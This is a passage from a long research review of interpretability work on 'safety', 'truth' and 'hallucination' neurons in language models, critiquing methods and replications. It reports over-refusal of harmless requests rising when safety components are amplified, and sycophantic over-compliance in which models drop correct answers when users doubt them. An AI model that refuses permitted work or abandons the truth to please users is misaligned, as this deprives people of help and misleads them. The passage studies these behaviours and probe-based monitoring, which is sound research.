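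These percentages describe different components in different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But "language-specific" is a strong description of Zhao's result, because an overlap near 30% would be far above chance. If each set contains less than 1% of the neurons, two random sets would share less than 1% of their members on average.

Chu and colleagues defined their safety neurons through a refusal direction. They wrote 51 pairs of requests that differ in a single word, such as "bomb" and "model", and recorded the residual stream while the model replied to each. The refusal direction d in a layer is the average vector for the replies to harmful requests minus the average for the replies to neutral ones. A neuron's score is

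c = average of a · (v · d)

where a is its activation during the reply to a harmful request and v is its row of V. If d is (2, 1), a neuron with row (1, 0.5) and an average activation of 3 scores 3 × (2 + 0.5) = 7.5. A neuron with row (−1, 2) scores 0 however active it is, because its row is at right angles to the refusal direction. The researchers kept the top 1% of neurons, or about 3,500 in Llama 2.

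The direction may capture more than refusal, because a refusal also differs from a set of instructions in tone, length and vocabulary. A neuron that contributes to any of these differences can score highly. But amplifying the selected neurons by a factor of 1.5 did increase the share of safe replies under an automated attack in all six models, for example from 27% to 88% in Qwen2.5.

In May 2026, by contrast, other researchers reported that single neurons can each be enough to control whether a model refuses.

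Most measurements of overlap compare one method's results on different datasets, so they don't show how far different methods agree. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tests four ways of locating the parts of a model responsible for safety. It measures overlap as intersection over union, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 100 that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. Three methods had low to moderate scores across datasets, and the researchers could not identify a safety region with the fourth. They concluded that current methods do not find a stable safety region independent of the dataset, but stressed that this does not negate the methods' success in particular settings.

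Chu and colleagues report much higher scores, from 0.72 to 0.91, but they compared random samples that each contained 80% of the same 51 pairs, so any two samples shared most of their requests. Their test shows that the selection doesn't depend on a handful of requests. The lower scores come from changing the dataset, which is a harder test.

### Separating safety from general ability

If safety has its own neurons, developers could strengthen it without making a model less capable. Shi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. In a Qwen model, they suppressed the selected neurons and, for comparison, random neurons from the same layers.

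| Qwen model | Unsafe replies, risk in image | Unsafe replies, risk in text | Multilingual maths | General image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.7% | 19.6% | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| Random neurons suppressed | 26.1% | 20.7% | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Safety neurons suppressed | 51.2% | 58.4% | 69.2 | 66.1 |

The selected neurons clearly mattered for safety, and the model did as well on the ability tests without them as without random ones. The effect was this specific partly because the researchers had excluded neurons that were also important for harmless inputs. The result shows that some neurons affect safety much more than general ability, but not that all of a model's safety depends on such neurons.

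Shi and colleagues also trained only the selected neurons to make the model safer. The share of unsafe replies fell to 6.2% when the risk was in an image and 5.5% when it was in text. They called these neurons irreplaceable as targets for training, but training an equal proportion of random neurons lowered the rates to 7.7% and 7.3%, which is 94% and 87% of the improvement. Successfully changing a behaviour by altering one part of a model is weak evidence that the behaviour was located there, as Hase and colleagues found for facts.

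This also makes it harder to interpret a similar success by Zhao and colleagues. They trained only the neurons they had identified as safety neurons, using 50 examples of refusals, and reduced Llama 3's average rate of harmful replies under four kinds of attack from 65.5% to 2.0%. The model's score on school mathematics rose from 63.2 to 69.6. The training improved safety without harming this ability, but training random neurons might have worked nearly as well.

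Another of Zhao's experiments provides evidence for both sides. The team wanted Llama 2 to stay safe after later training on mathematics, so they strengthened only the safety neurons that were not also important for ordinary text. After the mathematics training, the model's rate of harmful replies was 26%, compared with 41% without this preparation. The team said they could not reduce the rate to zero because too few safety neurons were free of this overlap.

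*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* argues more directly against a separation between safety and utility. When the researchers removed components that also contributed to general usefulness, the safety regions from different datasets overlapped even less. They described this as persistent entanglement between safety and utility. This may be because the components that recur most reliably across datasets are often general ones, so excluding them makes the search more specific but less stable.

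The disagreement is partly about what counts as general ability. A model can keep its score in mathematics while becoming less willing to answer harmless questions, and Chen's results suggest that safety is most closely tied to this willingness. Chu and colleagues tested this willingness after permanently amplifying the attention heads in their refusal mechanism and, in some models, the safety neurons too. Accuracy on four standard tests fell by about two points on average. The refusal rate for harmless requests that look suspicious rose in five of the six models, with the largest increase in Mistral, from 31.6% to 48.3%. In Llama 2, it fell from 69.4% to 64.2%.

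Shi and colleagues found a much smaller side effect. After they trained the selected neurons, their Qwen model answered 98% of the harmless requests in a test for excessive refusal, down from 100%. The two teams used different models, test questions and interventions, so we can't attribute the gap to their choice of neurons.

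## Truth neurons (2025)

Each knowledge neuron was supposed to help express a particular fact. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a much more general claim, that a small set of neurons helps a language model choose the true answer, whatever the question is about. They cite Niu and colleagues' critique of knowledge neurons, which shares an author with their paper, and they added safeguards that the 2021 search lacked.

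### Comparing support for two answers

The search used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions written to prompt models to repeat popular falsehoods. In the original multiple-choice version, a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without using the questions. Li and colleagues therefore used a newer version, which pairs one true answer with one false answer. They put the answers in random order, labelled them A and B, and told the model to reply with only the letter.

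They scored each neuron by integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues had done, but they did so twice per question, once for each answer's letter. The difference is

D = Attr(letter of the true answer) − Attr(letter of the false answer)

If a neuron raises the probability of the true answer's letter by 0.10 and lowers the other letter's probability by 0.05, D is 0.15. If it raises both by the same amount, D is 0. The search covered attention layers as well as feed-forward layers, so "neuron" has a broader meaning here than in most of the earlier studies.

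Li and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, reasoning that they couldn't study how a model recognises the truth if it lacked the relevant knowledge. To be selected, a neuron had to exceed a set percentage of the highest value in its type of layer on at least 40% of these questions.

The team used a t-test to check whether a neuron's average D was further above zero than random variation between questions would explain. At the usual 5% level, about 5,000 of 100,000 irrelevant neurons would pass the test by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. The team also selected neurons on one half of the questions and ran the t-tests on the other half, so a neuron could not pass just because it fitted the questions used to choose it.

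Li and colleagues weakened these safeguards by choosing the filter's percentage by hand for each model. They started at 20% and adjusted it until suppressing the neurons noticeably changed performance but left the model able to follow instructions. The final values ranged from 1% to 25%. Adjusting a setting until an effect appears will usually produce one, so the effect in all six models is less impressive.

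### Results for six models

Li and colleagues suppressed each model's truth neurons and measured the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, averaged over ten runs with the answers reshuffled. For comparison, they suppressed an equal number of neurons drawn at random from the whole model. They also tested the truth neurons on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that they converted to a two-option format, and on MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

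| Model | Truth neurons | TruthfulQA, unchanged | TruthfulQA, random neurons suppressed | TruthfulQA, truth neurons suppressed | TriviaQA, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67 | 65.91 | 58.59 | 63.51 → 62.90 | 62.10 → 62.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55 | 55.47 | 49.90 | 58.60 → 55.16 | 51.87 → 44.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76 | 51.42 | 49.38 | 60.07 → 59.46 | 50.81 → 28.13 |
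| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15 | 62.10 | 43.31 | 70.15 → 62.41 | 61.29 → 53.85 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06 | 58.46 | 50.04 | 63.39 → 52.09 | 45.21 → 44.73 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89 | 61.85 | 49.35 | 59.09 → 49.88 | 58.68 → 55.73 |

The largest effect was in Llama-3.1-8B, where suppressing 37 neurons cut accuracy by almost 19 points, while suppressing random neurons did not change it. Accuracy fell fairly evenly across TruthfulQA's categories, though it fell less on questions about which celebrity matches a description. Li and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode truthfulness in general rather than knowledge of particular subjects.

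All six drops on TruthfulQA were statistically significant, but the ten runs reused the same questions in a different order. The test therefore shows that the drops don't come from the order of the answers, but it is little evidence of how the models would do on new questions. OLMo-2-7B's drop was 1.38 points, or about 11 of 790 questions.

With two options, guessing gives 50%. After suppression, four of the models scored between 49.35% and 50.04%, so they no longer did better than guessing. OLMo-2-7B was barely above chance even before suppression, at 50.76%. If it was mostly guessing, many of the "correctly answered" questions used to find its truth neurons were lucky guesses, which can't show how a model recognises the truth.

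Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy of 43.31% is harder to explain, because a model that couldn't tell true answers from false ones would score about 50%. TruthfulQA's false answers are designed to be tempting, so a model that had lost its ability to resist them might choose them more often than not, which would support Li and colleagues' claim. The drop could also come from replies that contain no valid letter, if these count as wrong. If 13% of the replies were invalid and the rest were guesses, accuracy would be about 43%, but the paper doesn't report how many were invalid. The model might also still favour the true answer but give the wrong letter for it.

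A model that always replied "A" would average 50%, but its score on 790 questions would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points because the answers were in random order. In the paper, Llama-3.1-8B's scores after suppression have a spread of 0.88 points. If that is a standard deviation, the model was probably still choosing partly by the content of the answers, and not just repeating a letter.

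### Truth or the format of the answer

Suppressing OLMo-2-7B's 655 truth neurons barely changed its TruthfulQA score but reduced its MMLU score from 50.81% to 28.13%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues counted lower MMLU scores as evidence that the neurons' influence generalises beyond TruthfulQA. But a loss of some general ability could also explain such a large drop on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. By contrast, studies of safety neurons used tests of general ability to check that suppression did not affect other behaviour.

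The control with random neurons, which Li and colleagues report only for TruthfulQA, does not settle this. A few neurons can be vital to everything a model does, and a random sample will almost always miss them. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that suppressing a handful of such neurons reduced scores to zero on tests of mathematics, programming and factual questions. Li and colleagues found that a looser filter let in neurons whose suppression damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Some such neurons may also have passed the stricter filter.

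All three of their tests also required the model to answer with a letter, which is a task in itself. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied how two models do this, using probes trained on school science questions with four options. Just after the last option, in the middle layers, the probes could decode the position of the winning option. They could decode its letter only in later layers, close to the point where the model gives its answer. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options, the early signal still followed the position, while the late signal followed the new letter.

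Wong and colleagues concluded that the models first choose an option and then attach a letter to it. A neuron that helps only with the second step would be important for accuracy without carrying information about truth. Most truth neurons were in the middle layers, with smaller clusters in later ones, so their location fits either step.

This suggests that some truth neurons may help the model give its answers as letters, or contribute to its general ability, rather than encode truth. It is an inference from the study's design and results, and no experiment has confirmed it.

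Selecting neurons by the score D could include some that only help the model produce a letter. Suppose a model gives the letter of the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the other letter 0.2. If suppressing a neuron makes the model write words instead of a letter half the time, the two probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.1. The neuron's attributions are these drops, 0.4 and 0.1, so D is 0.3.

Li and colleagues also kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. The true answer was therefore always the one the model chose, so D can't separate support for the truth from support for the model's choice. Questions that the model gets wrong would separate them, because a truth neuron should support the true answer even when the model chooses a false one.

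In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On four-option TruthfulQA questions, the first probe was 76.3% accurate in Llama-3.1-8B, while the model itself was 56.7% accurate. In later layers, the directions used by the two probes were almost at right angles.

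Park and colleagues inferred that models often encode the right answer but fail to give it. That inference needs some caution for TruthfulQA, because a decision tree can score 79.6% on an older version without reading the questions, and a probe trained on labelled answers might also learn superficial cues. Whether or not it does, the features that predict the right option can differ from those that predict the model's choice.

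The results for individual models don't all support the rival interpretation. In Mistral-Nemo and OLMo-2-13B, suppressing the neurons brought scores on both two-option tests close to 50%, but MMLU fell by only 0.48 and 2.95 points. Neurons for truth in general should affect MMLU too, so these may help specifically with the two-option format. They might also help models reject convincing falsehoods, since Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers that sound plausible for TriviaQA. Qwen lost seven points on TruthfulQA, while its TriviaQA score hardly changed and its MMLU score rose slightly. It could still answer with letters, but its truth neurons seem to matter little outside TruthfulQA.

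Two further tests would help distinguish between the explanations. The first keeps the letters but requires no knowledge of what is true. Wong and colleagues used such a task: the prompt says that an object is white, and the model must pick the letter for "white" from four colours. The second test asks the TruthfulQA questions without letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the full answers. If the neurons encode truth, suppressing them should reduce accuracy only in the second test, whereas if they encode letters, it should reduce accuracy only in the first. If accuracy falls in both, the neurons probably serve some more general ability.

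Yavuz's experiment with capital cities, which also used options A and B, shows why such controls matter. The same neuron had the strongest effect for all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options. Suppressing the group of 12 neurons also cut the margin for the right answer by 24% on ten new questions, so their effect generalised even though they showed no sign of carrying information about particular capitals.

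As of early December 2026, no retest of the truth neurons themselves appears to have been published. The nearest study is *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), which tests whether neurons can be used to detect truthfulness, whereas Li and colleagues tested only whether neurons influence it. The study ranked feed-forward neurons by how well their activations pick out the truthful option. Most were close to chance, but a small minority did much better. The best neurons' value vectors promoted words with no apparent connection to truth, and the neurons' activations depended on context. These results support the claim that some neurons predict truthfulness, but they don't show that Li and colleagues' neurons are among them.

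### A shared truth direction

If models represent truth in a general way, that representation might be a direction instead of a set of neurons. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that no such direction exists. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven collections of questions on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For most pairs of probes, the cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.5. The main exception was the pair trained on two general-knowledge collections, which had a similarity above 0.7.

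Probes with more similar directions also worked better on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.59. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six collections and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. With an L1 penalty, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates. This low overlap is weaker evidence than the failure to transfer, because an L1 penalty can keep different coordinates from the same correlated group in different probes.

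"Orthogonal" is also too strong a word for a similarity just below 0.5. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of the paper's main model usually have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.2 would suggest that the tasks have something in common.

Whether a truth direction transfers also depends on the layer and the difficulty of the task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest effect in Li and colleagues' study, on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

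In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on these statements but classified negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked for both. A probe trained on simple sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 also transferred to statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 in layer 25. But a probe trained on counting cities in lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five.

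The truth directions also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, the directions for simple facts became almost orthogonal to the earlier ones in many layers. Li and colleagues selected their neurons with a single form of instruction, so those neurons may matter mainly for that instruction.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between models, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable ones. The signal may also have more than one source. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes two, one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one that comes mainly from the answer itself. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the signal as consistency with most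 of the examples in the training data, which would be a poor guide to truth on questions about popular misconceptions.

The strongest evidence for a shared direction comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). They tested five types of truth in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But the probes failed when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, and when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the user's instruction.

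Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the types of truth and lying together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probes. They argue that a general direction can exist even if training on a single domain fails to find it. They also object to ordinary cosine similarity, because it gives equal weight to dimensions along which the activations barely vary. Their alternative is

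cos_Σ(u, w) = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu · wᵀΣw)

where u and w are the directions of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much activations vary and vary together. Suppose there are only two dimensions, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. With the new measure, it is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because the two probes agree on the dimension that varies most.

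The new measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The new measure is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes this result less surprising. If one probe classifies those data almost perfectly, another whose scores correlate strongly with it will normally do well too. The result undermines the use of low cosine similarity as evidence against a shared direction, but it doesn't explain away the failures to transfer.

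Joint training could also succeed if several domains have separate truth directions that don't interfere, because the sum of those directions would work in all of them. Azizian and colleagues found that the sum of seven separate probes did about as well as one probe trained on all seven collections. Transfer from one type of truth to another is better evidence that the types have something in common, because a probe trained only on definitions has no examples from which to learn a separate direction for fiction.

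Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions influence a model's answers, by shifting the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model along them while it compared a correct answer with a wrong one. Shifting along domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while shifting along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The researchers suggest that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers. If so, a general direction could help people monitor a model for falsehoods but not make it more truthful.

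## Hallucination neurons (2025)

Gao, Chen and colleagues reported in *H-Neurons* (December 2025) that the activity of a small set of neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those in a model's feed-forward layers, can reliably predict whether an answer is a hallucination. They also linked these neurons to a broader tendency to go along with whatever the user asks, and traced them back to pretraining.

### From ten answers to a few dozen neurons

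A model picks its words partly at random, so it sometimes gets a question wrong by chance. To filter out these cases, Gao and colleagues asked the model each TriviaQA question ten times. They kept a question only if all ten responses were correct, or if all ten were wrong answers and none was a response like "I don't know". This produced 1,000 examples of each kind. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that held the answer, such as a person's name, to separate them from filler like "The answer is".

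For every neuron and token, the team measured how large the neuron's contribution was compared with the output of its whole layer:

CETT = ‖a · v‖ / ‖h‖

Here a is the neuron's activation, v is its row of V, h is the layer's output and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.3 to an output of length 6 scores 0.05. The scores in a layer don't add up to 1, because contributions that point in opposite directions partly cancel. The score also doesn't reflect the direction of a neuron's contribution.

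Gao and colleagues averaged these scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens of each reply. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to distinguish the answer tokens of hallucinated replies from all other tokens, including the answer tokens of correct replies. This was meant to exclude neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes anything at all. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". They make up 0.01% of the neurons in Gemma-3-4B, or about 35 of 348,160. Llama-3.1-8B has only about nine.

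The strength of the penalty determines how many neurons the probe selects. Gao and colleagues chose the strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on separate examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA when the selected neurons were suppressed. The search therefore favoured sets of neurons that could be suppressed without making the model worse at trivia.

### Detection in six models

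Gao and colleagues tested the probes on a single answer per question, as a user would get. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine), and a set about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
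|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

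The selected neurons outperformed random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by 10 points or more. The probes were trained only on TriviaQA, so their success on the other datasets is good evidence that they detect something more general than the quirks of TriviaQA's questions.

According to the project's code page, thunlp's *H-Neurons*, a probe with an L2 penalty, which uses all the neurons, is typically only 1% to 3% more accurate than the sparse probe. So for monitoring a model, a few dozen neurons are nearly as good as hundreds of thousands. But as with the sentiment neuron, this doesn't show that the other neurons lack the information.

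The one failure is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where a probe using the selected neurons was right 43.1% of the time and one using random neurons 50.6%. A badly placed cut-off between hallucinated and faithful replies can't explain this result if the test set contained equal numbers of each, as the others did. A probe that ranks replies sensibly but has a bad cut-off labels nearly all of them the same way and scores about 50%. To score 43%, it must flag more of the faithful replies than of the hallucinated ones. Gao and colleagues nonetheless described the detectors as robust in all these settings.

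The high scores on invented entities may also be easier to achieve than they look. When asked about a medicine that doesn't exist, a model presumably either replies that it doesn't exist or hallucinates a manufacturer. A probe could separate these replies just by detecting refusals, which would explain how random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 80.9%.

### A tendency to comply

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and tested for over-compliance, their term for satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety. They used four tests. In the first, the question contains a false premise, such as that cats have feathers. In the second, the model is given a text with false information and answers a question about it. The third checks whether the model abandons a right answer when the user doubts it, and the fourth combines harmful requests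 with prompts designed to get around safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests. The average increase was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The increase was not always steady. Gemma-3-4B's compliance with doubtful users rose at first, then fell as the factor increased further.

These results support a claim about compliance more than one about hallucination. Only the test with false premises comes close to measuring whether the model makes things up. In the second test, the researchers asked the model to answer from the text it was given, so adopting the false information could count as following instructions. They used random neurons as a baseline for detection but report no runs with random neurons for any of the four tests.

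Nguyen ran this missing control on Gemma-3-4B in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*. Nguyen repeated the search and found 38 neurons that detected hallucinations with 76.5% accuracy, close to the original 76.9%. According to *Progress*, a log of the same replication, compliance on the test with false information was 64.2% with these neurons suppressed and 70.5% with their activations tripled. Suppressing or tripling random neurons left it at about 66%. The 6.3-point difference between suppressing and tripling the selected neurons is modest, but this comparison is the clearest evidence that they influence compliance more than arbitrary neurons do.

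### The claim about pretraining

To find out when the neurons acquire their role, Gao and colleagues applied the trained probes to the base models, which have gone through pretraining but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. Activations in a base model tend to differ in size from those in the instruction-tuned model, so the original cut-off between "hallucinated" and "faithful" may not fit. They therefore measured AUROC, which needs no cut-off because it is the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one.

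Suppose a probe gives two hallucinated answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one, and the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. For large collections it is quicker to rank all the answers from lowest to highest. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, a study of medical questions, use the formula

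AUROC = (R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁n₀)

where R is the sum of the hallucinated answers' ranks and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. In the example, the hallucinated answers rank third and fifth, which gives (8 − 3)/6, the same result.

In all six base models, the probes scored well above 0.5 on the three collections of real questions, and in both Mistral models they scored above 0.86 on TriviaQA. Gao and colleagues also found that instruction training had changed the weights of the selected neurons less than the weights of most other neurons. They concluded that the selected neurons emerge during pretraining.

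This is plausible for detection. However, the neurons were compared with guessing rather than with random neurons, which already did better than guessing in the instruction-trained models. The base-model experiments also tested only whether the neurons predict hallucinations, not whether amplifying them makes a base model more compliant, so they don't show that over-compliance itself originates in pretraining.

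### Six domains

TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ cover different subjects, but all three ask factual questions. In April 2026, Vaddi and Vaddi's *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* extended the search to six domains and five models with three to eight billion parameters. They trained an L1 probe on each domain and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test domains were the same and 0.563 when they differed. The gap appeared in every model, ranging from 0.160 to 0.294.

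The table shows averages over the five models. The last column comes closest to testing the original claim, because its probes were trained on TriviaQA.

| Domain | The model's task | AUROC, probe from same domain | AUROC, probe from TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer a trivia question in its own words | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Law | Choose one of five summaries of a court's ruling | 0.796 | 0.582 |
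| Finance | Label the sentiment of a sentence | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | Choose one of four answers | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Morality | Make a yes-or-no moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Code | Say whether a piece of code is vulnerable | 0.585 | 0.510 |

Vaddi and Vaddi counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. This is reasonable for trivia, where a model that doesn't know a name may invent one, but hard to justify for the other tasks. A model that labels a neutral sentence about a company's earnings as positive has misjudged the sentence without making anything up. The same is true of a model that overlooks a flaw in code, and a "wrong" moral judgement is one that differs from the label in the dataset. Gao and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible outputs that are factually inaccurate or unsupported by evidence, which hardly covers these cases. A probe could therefore detect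 invented facts perfectly and still miss these errors.

The domains also differed in answer format. The probes transferred best between law and science, with an AUROC of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggested that this was because both domains involve structured reasoning. But they are also the only two domains in which the model picks from four or five written options, so the shared format may explain the transfer.

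Format could also help explain why some probes did much worse than guessing. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as a sign of opposing hallucination mechanisms. A simpler possibility is that the model's errors are mostly "yes" answers on code and mostly "no" answers on moral questions. Neurons that are active for "yes" would then predict errors on code but correct answers on moral questions. Chance may also have contributed, since the moral test used only 66 answers and the probe scored just 0.563 on code. For another model, the moral test set had only 26 answers.

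Better-controlled studies support a weaker version of Vaddi and Vaddi's conclusion. Vankadaru and colleagues tested probes on four collections of medical questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes transferred fairly well between two collections of multiple-choice exam questions (0.762 and 0.821). A probe trained on expert-labelled questions about research papers scored only about 0.55 on those exams, although both covered medicine.

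Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, avoided the problem of defining hallucination by studying invented references. They trained separate probes to detect false author names, titles, venues, years and identifiers in references produced by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each probe scored between 0.812 and 0.922 on its own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. These errors are all clearly hallucinations and come from the same references, but the tokens differ greatly between fields, so there is little reason to expect a probe trained only on names to work on years.

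Probes can also perform worse on tasks close to their original purpose. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on whole hidden states instead of single neurons and tested them on a new dataset. They scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though the training data had included summaries. Gao's claim has held up best for short factual answers, and these detectors, like the truth probes that failed to transfer between some tasks, need testing on the kind of text they will monitor.

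### Two interchangeable neurons

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues asked whether other neurons would work as well as the ones the search returns. They were concerned about the L1 penalty, which tends to keep only one neuron from each correlated group.

Suppose neurons A and B always have the same score, and the best prediction requires their weights to add up to 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then give identical predictions. The L1 penalty is 2λ for all three, so the calculation favours none of them. The L2 penalty squares the weights, which makes it 4λ, 2λ and 4λ, so it favours an even split.

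If B's scores are always 1% larger than A's, the probe can make the same prediction with a weight of 2 on A or about 1.98 on B. The L1 penalty is lowest when B gets all the weight, so A gets exactly zero. With an L2 penalty, the weights would be about 0.99 on A and 1.00 on B. A predicts hallucinations just as well as B, but a researcher who used L1 would report only B. With a slightly different sample of questions, L1 might have selected A instead.

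Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma-3-4B, separately for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, and found 10, 8 and 4 neurons respectively. Two of the five checks they then applied use the Jaccard index, another name for the intersection over union used for safety regions. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets share 4 neurons out of 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different ones, so the index is 4/14, or 0.29.

| Check | Level that raises a concern | Result for Gemma-3-4B |
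|---|---|---|
| Does a selected neuron have a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one? | More than about 30% do | 19 of 22 do |
| Does the search find the same neurons in resampled training data? | Average Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Are the neurons chosen with L1 also the top-ranked ones with L2? | Less than 50% are | 0% to 25% are |
| Does changing them do more than changing random neurons in the same layers? | No fixed level | Small differences in accuracy |
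| Do other datasets or models give the same neurons? | Jaccard index near zero | 0.29 at most between datasets; no neuron in all three |

The first three results fit the example of neurons A and B well, but the second and third follow largely from the first. If many neurons carry similar information, L1 regularization will select among them unpredictably and L2 regularization will spread its weight over them.

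Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 also share only about half of their variation (0.7² = 0.49), and the part that predicts hallucinations might be in the half they don't share. The selected neurons' correlations with their closest partners ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, so some have near-duplicates and others have only loosely similar partners. A more direct test would be to delete the selected neurons and train a new probe on the rest, as Donnelly and Roegiest did for sentiment.

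The overlap of 4 neurons out of 14 can be used to argue for or against the claim. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from 348,160 neurons, would almost never share even one, so the search clearly finds something that the two datasets have in common. But 10 of the 14 neurons were found for only one dataset. Cavus and colleagues also found three neurons shared by Gemma on TriviaQA and MedGemma, a medical version of the same model, on BioASQ. They describe the claim as refined rather than refuted.

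Others found the same instability. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their probes with different random seeds, the average Jaccard index between the sets of selected neurons was 0.467, which for two sets of ten would mean about six in common. Nguyen's top-ranked neuron disappeared from the probe when the L1 penalty was loosened, as one would expect if it had been a proxy for other neurons.

Vankadaru and colleagues tested whether other neurons can replace the selected ones. They ranked the neurons of one layer by their individual AUROC and compared the top ones with random sets. The top neurons did better in sets of fewer than about 50, but the difference had vanished by about 300 neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe. Gao's comparison with random neurons used sets of roughly nine to a few hundred neurons, where careful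 selection matters most.

Part of this redundancy may have little to do with hallucination. The scores combine four collections with very different error rates, so a probe could do well just by recognising which collection a question came from. Meditron's error rates ranged from 5% to 74%. Ranking its answers by the error rate of their collection alone would give an AUROC of 0.77, close to the reported 0.796. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same ranking would give 0.67, well below the reported 0.863, so its result is much better evidence that information about errors is widely spread.

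### A mismatched comparison

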